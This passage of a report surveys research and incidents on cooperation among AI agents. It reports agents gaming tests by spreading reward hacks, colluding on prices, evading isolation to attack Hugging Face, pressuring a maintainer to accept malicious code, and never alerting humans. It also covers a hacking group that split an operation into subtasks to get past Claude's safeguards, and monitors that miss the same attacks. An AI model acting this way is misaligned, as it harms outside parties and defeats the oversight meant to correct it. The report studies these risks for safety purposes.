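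*Worse Together* is closer to existing products. In a blog post about the research, Paliskara and colleagues point to a DoorDash tool that lets several people's agents add to one group order, and to OpenAI's "dots", which give each person an agent in a space shared with teammates. But the paper's scenarios guarantee a shortage or a clash, and many of the simulated users tell their agents not to wait for them. Real users would face fewer clashes and could settle some in person. The failure rates probably won't apply to real products, but on any platform that delivers messages late, an agent can place an order before reading them.

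The failures may carry over to agents from separate firms more easily than the fixes do. A delivery company can block orders while messages are unread, and a research group can appoint a lead for its cluster, but when the agents belong to separate firms, there may be nobody with the authority to do either.

Real incidents offer only partial confirmation. Anderson's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, published by the Cooperative AI Foundation, discusses the three-language conflict alongside three real cases, including an attack by OpenAI agents on the company Hugging Face. In the real cases, agents worked together in ways that did harm or broke rules, but they did not sabotage one another. So far, the best-known incidents provide more evidence of unwanted cooperation than of open conflict between agents.

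That balance could shift with how developers train their models. Anderson describes a simulated business competition, Vending Bench Arena, in which Claude models lied, threatened rivals and refused to pay refunds. Anthropic attributed this to training on business tasks and training meant to protect the models from hostile agents. When it left that training out of Opus 4.8, the behaviour disappeared. A test of one model may therefore be a poor guide to how its successor will behave.

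Tests with real users would help, and Anthropic's *Project Deal* was a step toward them. For one week, Claude agents handled every deal in a marketplace for the belongings of employees at the company's San Francisco office. Unlike simulated users, the employees had a real stake in the outcome. But a buyer can decline an offer, while people who share a full calendar or a limited budget are affected by one another's agents whether or not they agree to anything.

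## Cooperation nobody asked for: price-fixing and the Hugging Face attack

The agents that emptied fisheries and wasted computing budgets often didn't cooperate, even though they had good reasons to. In other settings, agents have coordinated quickly without being asked, sometimes even after their developers had tried to keep them apart.

Anthropic placed three to eight agents in a market where they all sold the same product, paid the same wholesale price and tried to maximise their own profit. Economists call this Bertrand competition. Customers buy from the cheapest seller, so sellers should undercut one another until almost no profit is left. When the agents had a private channel, they began to collude almost immediately. In the first round, one agent pointed out that "a price war just burns everyone's margin", and by the third round the agents had explicitly agreed on minimum prices.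 When the researchers removed all direct channels, the agents matched one another's prices to the penny by reading a public listings board.

### Why matching prices needs no agreement

Suppose $n$ sellers pay \$10 for the product and all charge a higher price $p$. They split the customers equally, so if there is one sale per round, each earns $(p-10)/n$ on average. A seller that undercuts by a penny wins the whole sale and earns almost $p-10$. But the others can see the new price on the board. If they respond by cutting prices until nobody makes a profit, the seller faces the same trade-off as a defector in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. With $\delta$ again the chance of another round, matching pays at least as well as undercutting when

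$$\frac{p-10}{n(1-\delta)} \ge p-10, \quad\text{that is, when}\quad \delta \ge 1-\frac{1}{n}$$

$\delta$ must be at least two-thirds for three sellers and at least seven-eighths for eight. Each seller can work this out alone from the listings.

Matching prices are weak evidence of collusion. Sellers competing hard on identical goods would also end up at the same price, just above cost. Copies of a model may also choose the same price independently, as they did with branch names. Anthropic describes the behaviour as collusion but doesn't report how high the matched prices were or what happened when a seller undercut the others.

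Tran and Yu (2026), in *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, test whether a seller's rival responds to a price cut by making it unprofitable, as it would in a real cartel. They copy a running market, force one seller in the copy to cut its price, and compare its rival's response with what the rival does in the original. Only one of nine prompted language models made the cut unprofitable in their pricing game, and most of the agents that wrote about price wars never started one.

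The two researchers also trained two versions of a small model, one against a rival that copied its last price and the other against a rival that kept undercutting it. When each version was paired with a copy of itself, both could earn the same cartel profits, so profits alone can't distinguish them. But the first ignored price cuts, while the second matched them, which made a 10% cut unprofitable in four of nine training runs. The difference matters to customers because a new seller can more easily undercut high prices that nobody defends.

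### How easily high prices collapse

Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) varied the seller agents in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*. The agents mostly ran on DeepSeek-R1 models, and the prompt made them either patient, by asking for long-run profit, or short-sighted.

| Sellers | Price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two patient | 22% |
| Three patient | 36% |
| Four patient | 11% |
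| Five patient | 3% |
| One patient, one short-sighted | 10% |
| Two with unequal access to price data | 7% |
| One language model, one simpler learning program | 2–8% |
| One larger and one smaller model, both patient | 21% |

Differences between sellers usually weakened collusion, but a difference in model size didn't, because the larger model led and the smaller one followed. Five sellers were too many to keep prices high. Anthropic's experiments included groups of up to eight, so a private channel may help larger groups sustain collusion, though those experiments also used different models.

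Pricing also depends on what the agents can see. *How language model agents reshape price competition* (Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues, 2026) found that agents could keep prices high when they set a price every round and saw the full history of their rivals' prices, which is the kind of information a public listings board provides. Agents that saw only summaries of their own profits, and updated their pricing less often, moved towards competitive prices when they played copies of themselves.

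Sellers that can talk to each other don't always collude. In *Emergent Social Intelligence Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), three sellers with a cost of 10 posted prices for ten rounds and could broadcast messages. The researchers counted a run as collusion if prices climbed or stayed at 15 or more. This happened in one of five runs with a plain prompt, none of five with advice to value long-term returns, and three of five when the prompt also gave the sellers a patient personality. Five runs per prompt are too few to rank the prompts. Studies disagree about whether telling agents not to collude helps. Huang and colleagues found that such instructions were often insufficient, while Keppo and colleagues found that GPT-5-mini responded to them.

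In a second experiment by Huang and colleagues, two agents formed an alliance that shut out a third. Agents A, B and C queued for one processor, and each needed it for a six-hour stage and later a four-hour stage. The price rose after the first 20 hours. If the agents took turns, all three would finish the first stage after 18 hours, and none could afford the second at the higher price. An agent that had just finished a stage could move one of the others to the front of the queue. In four of six trials, A moved C to the front after finishing its first stage, and it never chose B. C often did the same for A, and in one run it wrote, "By reciprocating, I solidify a powerful alliance."

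When such moves were free, A and C tended to alternate and use up all the cheap hours:

$$6 + 6 + 4 + 4 = 20$$

Both finished, while B couldn't afford even its first stage. The alliance completed two jobs where simple queueing would have completed none, but at B's expense. When each move cost \$80, the alliance soon broke up.

### Forty-five agents looking for software flaws

Anthropic also tested whether coordination helps with authorised work. It asked 45 agents to find security flaws in 15 open-source programs. The agents shared a forum and reviewed one another's findings, and a separate agent decided which findings were new and valid. For comparison, other agents worked alone on separate parts of the code assigned to them.

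With the model Mythos Preview, the group found 266 flaws using 27 million tokens, and the separate agents found 21 using 6.5 million. That is about 9.9 flaws per million tokens for the group and 3.2 for the separate agents. The separate agents had been told to look in the core code, but about half of the flaws the group found were outside it, so this comparison overstates the group's advantage. Within the core code, both used a similar number of tokens per flaw.

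The group built its own tools, and its members specialised in particular kinds of flaw. It also decided where to search, which the separate agents couldn't do, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the advantage came from working together. The group found only 12 of the 21 flaws that the separate agents found.

### Twelve hundred agents on a message board

The largest known case of unsanctioned coordination occurred in July 2026, during an OpenAI cybersecurity test with tens of thousands of agents. OpenAI meant to keep the agents isolated from one another, but about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate. By 13 July, they had posted over 70,000 messages and files on a shared message board, and about 700 had joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

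Two employees of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI investigating the Hugging Face attack. Their report is *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). Most of the agents ran on an internal research model, and about 5% ran on GPT-5.6 Sol. Many had mistakenly been given impossible tasks, and they attacked Hugging Face's systems to try to find out how the test was scored so that they could pass anyway.

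The group organised itself quickly. Within three hours of the first message, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. About ten hours after the board appeared, the agent that started it handed its notes to a newcomer with the same task and a larger budget. The newcomer complained of "too many duplicate efforts" and began assigning work. It sent hundreds of assignments, about 10% of all those on the board while it was active. Agents that accepted them often passed parts on to others. In a random sample of 30 agents, nine had received work that led back to this coordinator. Other agents coordinated the attack itself and divided it into specialised "lanes". Over 90% of the 533 agents active on the board during the attack took part in it.

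The agents also invented rules for the tools they shared. Each "owner" was responsible for a resource, and agents used "HOLD" to tell others to leave it alone and "VETO" to block a proposal. In one case, a file that a team needed disappeared while its owner was silent. Another agent tested a backup, looked up what the group had done in a similar case, announced a countdown and replaced the file when nobody objected. The owner later thanked that agent.

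One agent's objection could also restrain the group. When an agent asked the board whether it could email the owner of a private dataset, a second agent objected that this would be social engineering (manipulating a person to gain access), and the first dropped the idea. But ethical doubts rarely stopped agents from attacking. Very few considered alerting a human, and none did.

### Agents that put their own task at risk

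Some agents ran experiments that could ruin their own chance of passing, because the results would help the others. The coordinator appointed recruiters to find agents that had little budget left and persuade them to volunteer. One reluctant volunteer received the message "please honor commit" and appears to have gone ahead. Several of these agents crashed or ended their own runs while supplying information to the board.

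This differs sharply from the public goods games, where many recent models kept their points and let others contribute. Wijk and colleagues saw little sign of free-riding, and some agents wrote that helping would be "altruistic". But many volunteers believed they no longer had any chance of a pass and so had little to lose. One agent that had proposed a type of experiment cancelled its own trial when it judged the risk too high.

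Most of the cooperation required no sacrifice. The investigators had AI agents classify the motives of 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour. Of these, 97 showed an interest in learning about the scoring, 25 had an assignment or cited the division of labour, and only 21 mentioned helping peers or strengthening the group. An agent could have several motives, and the investigators didn't check the classifications in detail. The agents mostly wanted the same information, and one agent's discovery was useful to all of them, so the incident was more like a coordination problem than a social dilemma. In the three-language experiment, by contrast, agents had incompatible orders and sabotaged one another.

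Training may also have contributed. A researcher told the investigators that the agents had learned to collaborate with other agents in certain cases, but the investigation didn't cover how the behaviour arose.

### Duplicated work and broken holds

The coordination was often clumsy. The founder of the main message board didn't know that some agents had set up another one about five hours earlier. Two agents separately invented personal mailboxes. Nobody posted in the first mailbox, and other agents took hours to adopt the second agent's idea. Until then, messages piled up in one enormous list.

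Agents also broke one another's rules. One announced a risky step, gave the others about 40 seconds to veto it, and went ahead when nobody replied. Another found that somebody had overwritten its work despite a "HOLD" and suspected that the culprit was, in the investigators' paraphrase, "reckless or malign". After an agent accidentally posted under another's name and triggered an unwanted response, at least 19 agents used digital signatures, which let a reader verify who sent a message. However, one agent accepted a signed instruction without checking the signature.

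Sharing information also spread mistakes. The agents put much of their work into getting past a check that, as far as Wijk and colleagues know, OpenAI wasn't using. They had inferred from a research paper that the check was in place, and the belief spread through posts on the board. Even so, the investigators judge that the group reached several milestones that a single agent of similar ability probably couldn't have reached, however long it ran. Internal conflict didn't break up the group. Activity dropped on 12 July, when many agents stopped at once, probably because an outside process ended their runs.

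### The limits of the investigation

OpenAI supplied the data and could redact non-public information, though the investigators report no important redactions beyond those they mark. The investigators couldn't run the main model themselves. They estimate that their records cover a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board, and about 7% of the transcripts contain small entries that the agents falsified.

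A greater concern is that Wijk and colleagues delegated much of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved. It made errors that they missed for some time, and it tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agents it was describing. The researchers warn that its summaries may exaggerate how impressive and well coordinated the agents were. The counts of agents and messages are therefore more reliable than its accounts of individual agents' motives.

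The investigation also wasn't designed to estimate how often such incidents happen. It examined only the agents that used the board, out of tens of thousands in the test, and didn't address whether the behaviour was part of a wider pattern.

### How cheating spreads

The incident can't show whether contact with other agents made individual agents more willing to cheat, because many were looking for ways to cheat before they found the board. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) tested this with about 20,000 agents. Each received a programming problem with one faulty test that correct code would fail. The instructions forbade tricks to pass the test but allowed the agent to stop and report the problem.

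Agents running on GPT-5.6 Luna, the main model, cheated 7% of the time when working alone. In teams, agents could read what their teammates had submitted and whether the system had accepted it. Among agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. The effect appeared in every OpenAI model tested, but Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat.

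Agents seem to treat acceptance partly as permission to cheat. A sentence saying that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests was enough to make 30 of 68 lone agents cheat, although they had seen no example of cheating. But a teammate's cheat also shows agents how to pass a test that honest code can't, which may be why rejecting cheats gave only partial protection. An AI reviewer approved 1 of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents that then saw them also cheated.

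Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the work of six neighbours without any labels. One planted agent cheated in every round. The share of agents that cheated rose from 11% to 30% over three further rounds. Among agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others. When the agents moved on to a second problem, none cheated. Cheating did carry over in a different experiment, where agents solved two problems in one conversation. Of the agents that had seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated on the second problem, compared with 32% of those that hadn't.

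Most of these experiments used one model and began with a planted cheat. Claude Opus 5.5's resistance may not extend to other Claude models. *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026), which Vaid cites, found that Claude Opus 4.7 copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5. It also found that small models trained to cheat spread cheating to stronger ones through code and shared memory. Code review reduced cheats in the finished work, but reviewers sometimes rejected honest solutions too.

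### Are warnings enough?

*Mind Viruses* (Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues, 2026) is more reassuring. It studies ideas that prompt an agent to pass them on. In one test, six agents worked on a coding project, and one agent's prompt told it to spread a belief, such as devotion to whales or the view that AI should dominate people. The researchers had another model rewrite these prompts over many generations to make them more contagious.

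The whale idea spread well. In one group of Claude Haiku 4.5 agents, it spread to much of the team, which began planning a whale conservation project. The AI-dominance idea spread among agents running on DeepSeek V3.2, Gemini 3 Flash and a Qwen model, but not among those on Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 or GPT-5.4. Ideas also spread poorly when they had to pass through one agent to reach the rest. A brief warning in the agents' instructions made them almost immune. Papadopoulos and colleagues call the risk "real but currently limited".

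Warnings helped in Vaid's experiments too, but their effect depended on timing. When the record didn't show whether the system had accepted a cheat, 20% of agents cheated after an honest teammate warned them in the team chat. When the record marked the cheat as accepted, 82% cheated despite the same warning. In the networks, the cheating rate after three rounds was 12% with warnings and 30% without them.

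Devotion to whales, which spreads in one study, distracts a coding agent from its task, while the cheat that spreads in Vaid's study helps an agent pass. Every agent's instructions in Vaid's study already prohibited the cheat, but most agents broke that rule once they saw a cheat succeed. A warning therefore probably works better against an idea that interferes with an agent's work than against a shortcut that seems to help.

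### A thousand agents choose the same option

Agents can also converge when they gain nothing by it. In *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale*, De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia (2024; published in *Science Advances* in August 2026) gave each agent one of two meaningless options at random. They then showed one agent at a time what all the others had chosen and asked it to choose again. The prompt didn't ask the agents to agree.

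For almost all of the ten models, one formula described the chance of choosing the first option:

$$P(m) = \frac{1}{2}\left[1 + \tanh(\beta m)\right]$$

Here $m$ is the first option's lead, from −1 if nobody has chosen it to 1 if everybody has. The number $\beta$, which the researchers call the majority force, measures how strongly the model follows the crowd. If 60 of 100 agents hold the first option, $m = 0.2$. With $\beta = 1$, the next agent chooses that option about 60% of the time, which preserves the split. With $\beta = 4$, the agent chooses it 83% of the time, so the majority grows.

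Complete agreement is harder in a larger group, because one stray choice spoils it. When nearly everybody agrees, an agent dissents with a probability of about $e^{-2\beta}$. A group of $N$ agents will therefore contain less than one dissenter on average when

$$Ne^{-2\beta} < 1, \quad\text{or}\quad \beta > \frac{\ln N}{2}$$

For 1,000 agents, $\beta$ has to exceed about 3.5. For most models, the majority force also weakened as the group grew. De Marzo and colleagues estimated that agreement became impractical at about 30 agents for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o and 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was still well above the threshold at 1,000 agents, the largest group they studied. These models are old, and the more capable ones generally managed larger groups, so current models may have higher limits.

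Choosing between two meaningless options is about the easiest coordination problem. The agents didn't have to divide up work, give anything up or find out what others knew. De Marzo told Öz (2026), in *1,000 AI Agents Started Agreeing Without Anyone Telling Them To*, that the results show "a basic ingredient is in place", not that agents can work together on complex tasks.

The same pull towards the majority can lead a group to a bad choice. In *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (2026), agents that gave acceptable answers when asked alone could settle on an unacceptable position as a group if a large enough minority argued for it and never switched. Once the group had passed its tipping point, the researchers could remove that minority and the remaining agents would still hold the position, because they conformed to one another.

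## Does poor cooperation make coordinated harm less likely?

In 2026, language-model agents wasted shared computing budgets and sabotaged one another's software, and hundreds of agents worked together to attack a company. The table compares the main cases.

| Case | Shared goal? | Models | Result | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GovSim's fishery, pasture and river | No, but restraint pays | GPT-4o and others, 2024 | Best model sustained the resource in 53% of runs | Miscalculation |
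| Orchard with hidden rules | No | Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and others, 2026 | Every team stripped the trees | Distrust, selfish instructions |
| One-shot dilemmas | No | GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and others, 2025 | Nearly all defected | Selfish instructions |
| Company information game | Yes, by instruction | o3, 2025 | 17% of achievable output | Withholding, perhaps misread rules |
| Pairs of programmers | Nearly | GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, 2025 | 42–45% worse than one agent | Wrong expectations, broken promises |
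| Shared computing budget | No | Claude Opus 5, 2026 | 30% of the best result, against 64% for one coordinator | Idle agents |
| One program, three languages | No | Claude models, 2026 | Sabotage | Incompatible orders |
| Price competition | Partly | Anthropic's test agents, 2026 | Prices matched to the penny | Common interest in high prices |
| Hugging Face attack | Nearly | OpenAI internal model, GPT-5.6 Sol, 2026 | About 700 agents took part | Same obstacle, pooled findings |
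| Proof of Fermat's Last Theorem | Yes | Internal Claude model, 2026 | Finished in 11 days | Work that software could check |

In several of the failures, the agents could do the work when they didn't have to coordinate. One coding agent built both features more reliably than a pair did, and o3 reached 95% of the ceiling in the company game when a program answered its requests. Small changes to the set-up, such as a number in a prompt, an enforceable contract, or a rule that blocked orders while messages were unread, also made large differences. The scores are therefore a poor guide to what the same agents could do under other conditions.

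The proof and the attack have more in common with each other than with the failures. In both, a large group wanted the same result, kept a common record of its findings and could test whether a step had worked, by checking a proof in Lean or trying a stolen password on a server. But both groups also ran on newer models than most of the groups that failed, so the table can't separate the effect of a common goal from that of a better model.

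### The case for reassurance

Anyone who takes comfort from the failures is relying on three premises:

1. Coordinated harm requires agents to cooperate over a long period.
2. Agents fail at this kind of cooperation in tests.
3. They would fail in the same way if their aim were harmful.

There is evidence that poor cooperation makes coordinated harm less likely. Coordination gets harder as groups grow, and in one programming experiment success fell from 69% with two agents to 30% with four. Agents promised code checks that they never wrote. Cartels of five sellers could barely keep prices up. Conspirators would face all these problems, and they would also have to hide their messages and manage without a court or a manager to enforce promises.

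There is reason to expect the failures in the company game to carry over, because Yadav and colleagues deliberately left out message costs, bandwidth limits and competing incentives. They argue that their results probably understate the problems of real deployments. If copies of o3 can't pool a hundred facts even when these obstacles are absent, they seem far from able to carry out a secret operation against alert defenders.

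Even the Hugging Face attack offers some support for the idea that poor cooperation makes coordinated harm less likely. During the week that Wijk and colleagues examined, the agents never found a general way past the scorer. The investigators found it hard to tell how much of the coordination helped the agents and how much distracted them.

Few writers seem to defend the whole argument that poor cooperation makes coordinated harm less likely. *Why should we expect AIs to coordinate well*, a LessWrong post, questions the claim that AI systems will be especially good at coordinating, but accepts that people could lose power to AI systems even if those systems coordinate poorly. Wei Dai replies to the post that systems without explicit goals could still negotiate and jointly build a successor whose values are a compromise between their own.

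*A common sense argument for mutually misaligned AGIs* describes a related hope that people might be able to play several highly capable systems off against each other, because systems whose goals conflict with humanity's probably have goals that conflict with one another's too. This plan relies on the systems' conflicting goals, not on their incompetence. The three-language experiment gives reason for caution, because its agents fought with malware on a machine they all shared.

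Agents' ability to coordinate can improve abruptly. On Anthropic's test with scattered facts, groups of Mythos 5 agents did far better than groups of any other Claude model. Gradual improvement should produce clumsy attempts at coordinated harm before skilled ones, giving developers time to react, but an abrupt jump might not.

A clumsy attempt also serves as a warning only if somebody notices it. According to an OpenAI presentation that Wijk and colleagues cite, agents had been using unsanctioned message boards during training since May, two months before the attack. Anderson adds that OpenAI cleared the original board without noticing it, and that the agents eventually set it up again.

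### Harm without a conspiracy

Much of the harm that groups of agents could do requires little or no cooperation. Agents that flood a job queue or fight over a server, for example, do damage because they can't agree. In *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, Hammond and colleagues treat miscoordination and conflict as dangers alongside collusion, and they expect groups of agents to move into energy management, transport networks and other critical infrastructure. A low cooperation score may be weak evidence against collusion, but it is direct evidence of miscoordination and conflict.

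People can also do the coordinating themselves. In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed that a hacking group, GTG-1002, had used Claude for espionage. According to Anderson, the group had Claude split the operation into harmless-looking subtasks and had other Claude agents carry them out. Those agents didn't have to trust one another, keep promises or be told the operation's overall purpose. Safeguards applied to each subtask separately failed to stop the operation.

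Copies of a model can fail in similar ways without communicating. When Anthropic asked each agent in a group to create something impressive, over half built either a ray tracer, which draws images by simulating light, or a compiler that can compile itself. The agents could talk to one another, but those with similar projects still ran into similar failures.

Anderson applies the same idea to agents that become misaligned, meaning they start to pursue aims their developers don't want. Such behaviour might spread from agent to agent, as it seems to have done on the message board. It might also come from something the agents share. For example, many of a laboratory's agents may work in the same code repository, and something in it that triggers bad behaviour in one copy of a model could trigger it in all the copies at once. Anderson accepts this is less dangerous than a deliberate conspiracy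 but thinks developers underestimate it.

An example with invented numbers shows how much similarity matters for oversight. Suppose an AI monitor misses 10% of attacks. If three monitors make their mistakes independently, all three miss an attack with probability

$$0.1^3 = 0.001$$

or one time in a thousand. If the three are copies that always make the same mistakes, they still miss one attack in ten. For this reason, Anderson recommends monitoring agents with a different model, ideally one from a different family.

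### Changing the incentives

Agents that can cooperate but have no incentive to do so may start cooperating once the payoffs change. A small bonus greatly raised o3's output in the company game, and contracts restored most of the possible gain from cooperation in CoopEval. A criminal who runs a group of agents could offer similar incentives.

Tewolde and colleagues describe their approach as "morality-agnostic" because it can bring about cooperation among players that care only about themselves. Members of a cartel also cooperate out of self-interest. Courts won't enforce an agreement to fix prices, so contracts should be less useful to colluders than to honest partners. Repeated play can still sustain collusion, since each party can punish defectors without outside help.

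CoopEval found that cooperation fell sharply when partners kept changing, which suggests that an operator might weaken collusion by regularly changing which agents interact. This would also weaken legitimate cooperation, and it would do little against agents that already share a goal and don't need to build trust.

### When agents want the same thing

Defection in a prisoner's dilemma shows very little about how agents with a common goal would behave. Suppose players A and B care only about their combined points. Adding the two payoffs in each cell of CoopEval's table gives the following totals.

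| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 4 | 3 |
| **A defects** | 3 | 2 |

If B cooperates, the total is 4 when A cooperates and 3 when A defects. If B defects, the total is 3 when A cooperates and 2 when A defects. Cooperation is now the better reply to anything B does. With $c_A$ and $c_B$ marking cooperation as before, the total is

$$u_A + u_B = 2 + c_A + c_B$$

The minus sign that made cooperation costly to A has gone.

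CoopEval's other three games change in a similar way. In the public goods game, each contributed unit takes one point from the contributor and adds one and a half to the group's total. In the traveler's dilemma, the two sellers together always receive twice the lower price, so asking for the highest price cannot reduce the total. In the trust game, investing raises the total from 8 points to 20, and whether the partner shares the returns no longer matters, because sharing only moves points between the players.

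A model that defects in all four games to maximise its own points should therefore cooperate, or at least have no reason not to, when its goal is to maximise the group's total. Copies of a model that had acquired the same harmful aim would likewise share a goal. If anything, their earlier defections would show that they follow their objective closely.

There are two objections to this argument. Copies don't automatically share a goal, as the three Claude agents with different target languages showed. Agents also don't always adopt a goal stated in their prompt. In the company game, copies of o3 left many of one another's requests unanswered despite an instruction to maximise the group's revenue. The sums predict what agents will do if they pursue the total, but an instruction may not be enough to make them pursue it.

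In the Hugging Face attack, nobody told the agents to cooperate, but they would all have benefited from a general way to fool the scorer. Wijk and colleagues say that the board's members worked out how to generate the secret code that proved a task complete within hours of the board's creation. They then divided up the work of making the result look legitimate. A common interest seems to have produced more cooperation here than an explicit instruction did in the company game, though the models and tasks also differed.

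Anderson reports that, according to the UK AI Security Institute, copies of Anthropic's Mythos 5 also coordinated across test runs that were supposed to be separate. They did this through public code repositories, and they used GitHub accounts that other agents had created. One agent tried to pressure the maintainer of an open-source program into accepting malicious code. Anderson considers the coordination less serious than that of OpenAI's models.

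### How much a failed test should count

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability from evidence, shows why a failed test may deserve little weight. The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose you think there is a 30% chance that copies of a model could carry out a harmful joint operation if they tried, and you then see them fail a cooperation test.

The test is a weak one, with a vague prompt, few agents and little time. Even copies that were able to carry out such an operation would fail it 80% of the time, while copies that weren't would fail it 95% of the time. If $H$ means that they are able and $F$ that they fail the test, then

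$$P(H \mid F) = \frac{0.8 \times 0.3}{0.8 \times 0.3 + 0.95 \times 0.7} \approx 0.27$$

The estimate falls from 30% to 27%. A stronger test, which able copies would fail only 10% of the time, would lower it to about 4%.

| | Weak test | Strong test |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of failure if able | 80% | 10% |
| Chance of failure if unable | 95% | 95% |
| Estimate before the test | 30% | 30% |
| Estimate after a failure | 27% | 4% |

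A success on the weak test would matter much more than a failure. Able copies pass it 20% of the time and the others 5%, so a pass would raise the estimate from 30% to 63%. So one well-documented case of large-scale coordination can outweigh a long list of failures.

Ten failures on the weak test would lower the estimate to about 7% if the tests were independent. But if all ten use the same unhelpful prompt or the same kind of scaffold, the later failures add little evidence beyond the first.

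Real tests can be at least as weak as the one in the example. In GovSim, GPT-4o-mini and Qwen3.5 both looked unable to manage a shared resource until they were tested with a better prompt.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that finding no failures in safety tests doesn't establish reliability across settings. Similarly, agents may be able to cooperate even if tests haven't shown them doing so.

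### Skills that serve both sides

Training agents to cooperate better could cause harm, even if it reduces the dangers of poor cooperation. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020), which set out a research programme for the field, has a section on these risks. Better cooperation should help those who take part but may harm those left out. Online reputation systems, for instance, help honest traders trust one another, but they do the same for criminals.

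Agents can also use cooperative skills to coerce. An agent that understands what its partner wants can propose a fair deal or find the partner's weak spot. If it can bind itself to a promise, it can also bind itself to a threat. Cooperation often depends on some coercion, such as the penalty for breaking a contract, so according to the paper, developers probably can't easily train cooperative skills without coercive ones.

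*X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022) argues for training cooperation anyway, because cooperative systems should be better at acting together to restrain a power-seeking one, and because cooperation makes conflict less likely. The OpenAI message board provided a small example, when one agent's objection stopped another from trying to deceive a dataset's owner. But agents also used the board to organise the attack, and none of them alerted a human.

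The effect of cooperation on harm depends heavily on which agents or people it is meant to benefit. Paliskara and colleagues suggest training agents to consider the welfare of other agents and those agents' users. Some agents that joined the attack on Hugging Face gave concern for fellow agents as one of their reasons, although concern for users and outsiders would have counted against it.

An experiment by Anthropic shows a similar difficulty with trust. A Claude agent had to make 10 to 15 decisions, such as which route to take, using reports from four simulated scouts. One scout lied at a fixed rate, and the agent could detect the lies only by noticing contradictions between the reports. As the scout lied more often, the Sonnet models' accuracy fell to 62%, while Mythos 5's stayed near 85%.

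Agents do badly on this test if they trust too readily, and on the scattered-facts test if they give too little weight to a lone dissenter. Making agents more or less trusting in general would therefore help with one problem and worsen the other. Mythos 5 did best on both tests, so a model can improve on both at once. The experiments didn't test whether it would use its judgement about whom to trust to resist a harmful group or to take part in one more effectively.

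Anderson expects different training methods to produce different dangers. OpenAI believes that training agents to work under a lead agent was an important reason the agents on the message board deferred to others. If developers instead reward each agent for its own contribution, agents may claim undue credit or hide their work from one another. Competitive training might encourage them to exploit or fight other agents. Making agents stick firmly to their own tasks could protect them from a harmful group but also make them harder for people to correct.

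These predictions rest on a few incidents and experiments, and Anderson doesn't claim to know how the effects would combine. But the predictions do make it risky to treat a higher cooperation score as a safety gain without asking who benefits from the cooperation.

### What developers test

Developers usually publish a system card with a new model, describing the model's abilities, tests and known risks. In August 2026, Anderson counted only one multi-agent evaluation in system cards, a simulated business competition called Vending Bench Arena, apart from some basic capability tests in the Claude Opus 5 card.

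That count leaves out at least two examples. The blog post *Claude Opus 4.5 system card* (2025) describes a search test from that model's card in which Opus directed a team of other Claude agents. Opus scored about 12 points higher with a team of cheap Haiku agents than it did alone, and it led the same team much better than Sonnet did. Natural 20's *Mythos 5 just got released* reports that a team of Mythos 5 agents scored 93.3% on BrowseComp, a web-search test, which was higher than any single-agent version.

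These results are evidence against the idea that agents generally cooperate badly, at least when one agent is in charge and the work divides easily. But they measure how much a team helps with an authorised task, not whether agents with separate instructions would compete or whether agents that developers meant to isolate would find one another. The summary of agent safety tests in Anthropic's Opus 5 card covers misuse, influence operations and resistance to hidden instructions, none of which tests cooperation between agents.

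Anthropic's risk reports address the question more directly. Two from early 2026 list "Limited opportunity for collusion" under the claim that the model is unable to undermine the company's assessment of its alignment. A later report moves the heading to the alignment assessment itself. Limited opportunity is a different reassurance from lack of skill. It depends on which channels agents can find, and agents at OpenAI found one in the software that supplied their programming packages.

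In the September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, which includes more than collusion, from "very low" to "low". It attributed the change to greater uncertainty after recent disclosures about how models had behaved in cybersecurity tests.

The risk of coordinated harm from a group of agents depends on what they can access, whether they share a reason to act, and how much damage their permissions allow. A few office assistants that need approval for every purchase are more likely to get in one another's way than to conspire. But after July 2026, a laboratory that runs thousands of capable agents with internet access has good reason to treat coordinated harm as a real possibility unless strong tests show otherwise.

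### What official reports advise

Official advice mostly concerns who can control the agents. In their study for the Australian government, Reid and colleagues distinguish three arrangements: one organisation governs every agent, several organisations agree on common rules, or agents meet on the open internet with nobody in charge. The further a system is from the first arrangement, the less any single organisation can do to prevent or stop a failure.

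One organisation controlled all the OpenAI agents. This should be the easiest case for preventing harm, because the company could have isolated the agents properly, watched their messages or stopped them. According to Anderson, it had intentionally switched off its monitoring for these tests. The harm then spread to another company, so a system that starts under one organisation's control may not stay under it.

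Reid and colleagues identify a gap in multi-agent evaluation, which other safeguards depend on, and warn that some oversight methods rely on properties of current models that may not last. They also cite the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which found that people have fewer opportunities to intervene when agents fail and that interactions between agents add risks. Their study makes no policy recommendations.

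Hammond and colleagues call for tests of cooperative ability and of dangerous abilities that appear only in groups of agents, along with open-ended simulations and studies of how well test results match real deployments. They also point out that a growing number of proposals for making AI safer rely on several systems, and that collusion between those systems could undermine the proposals. For example, using one model to check another's work fails as a safeguard if the two collude.

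### What a reassuring test would need

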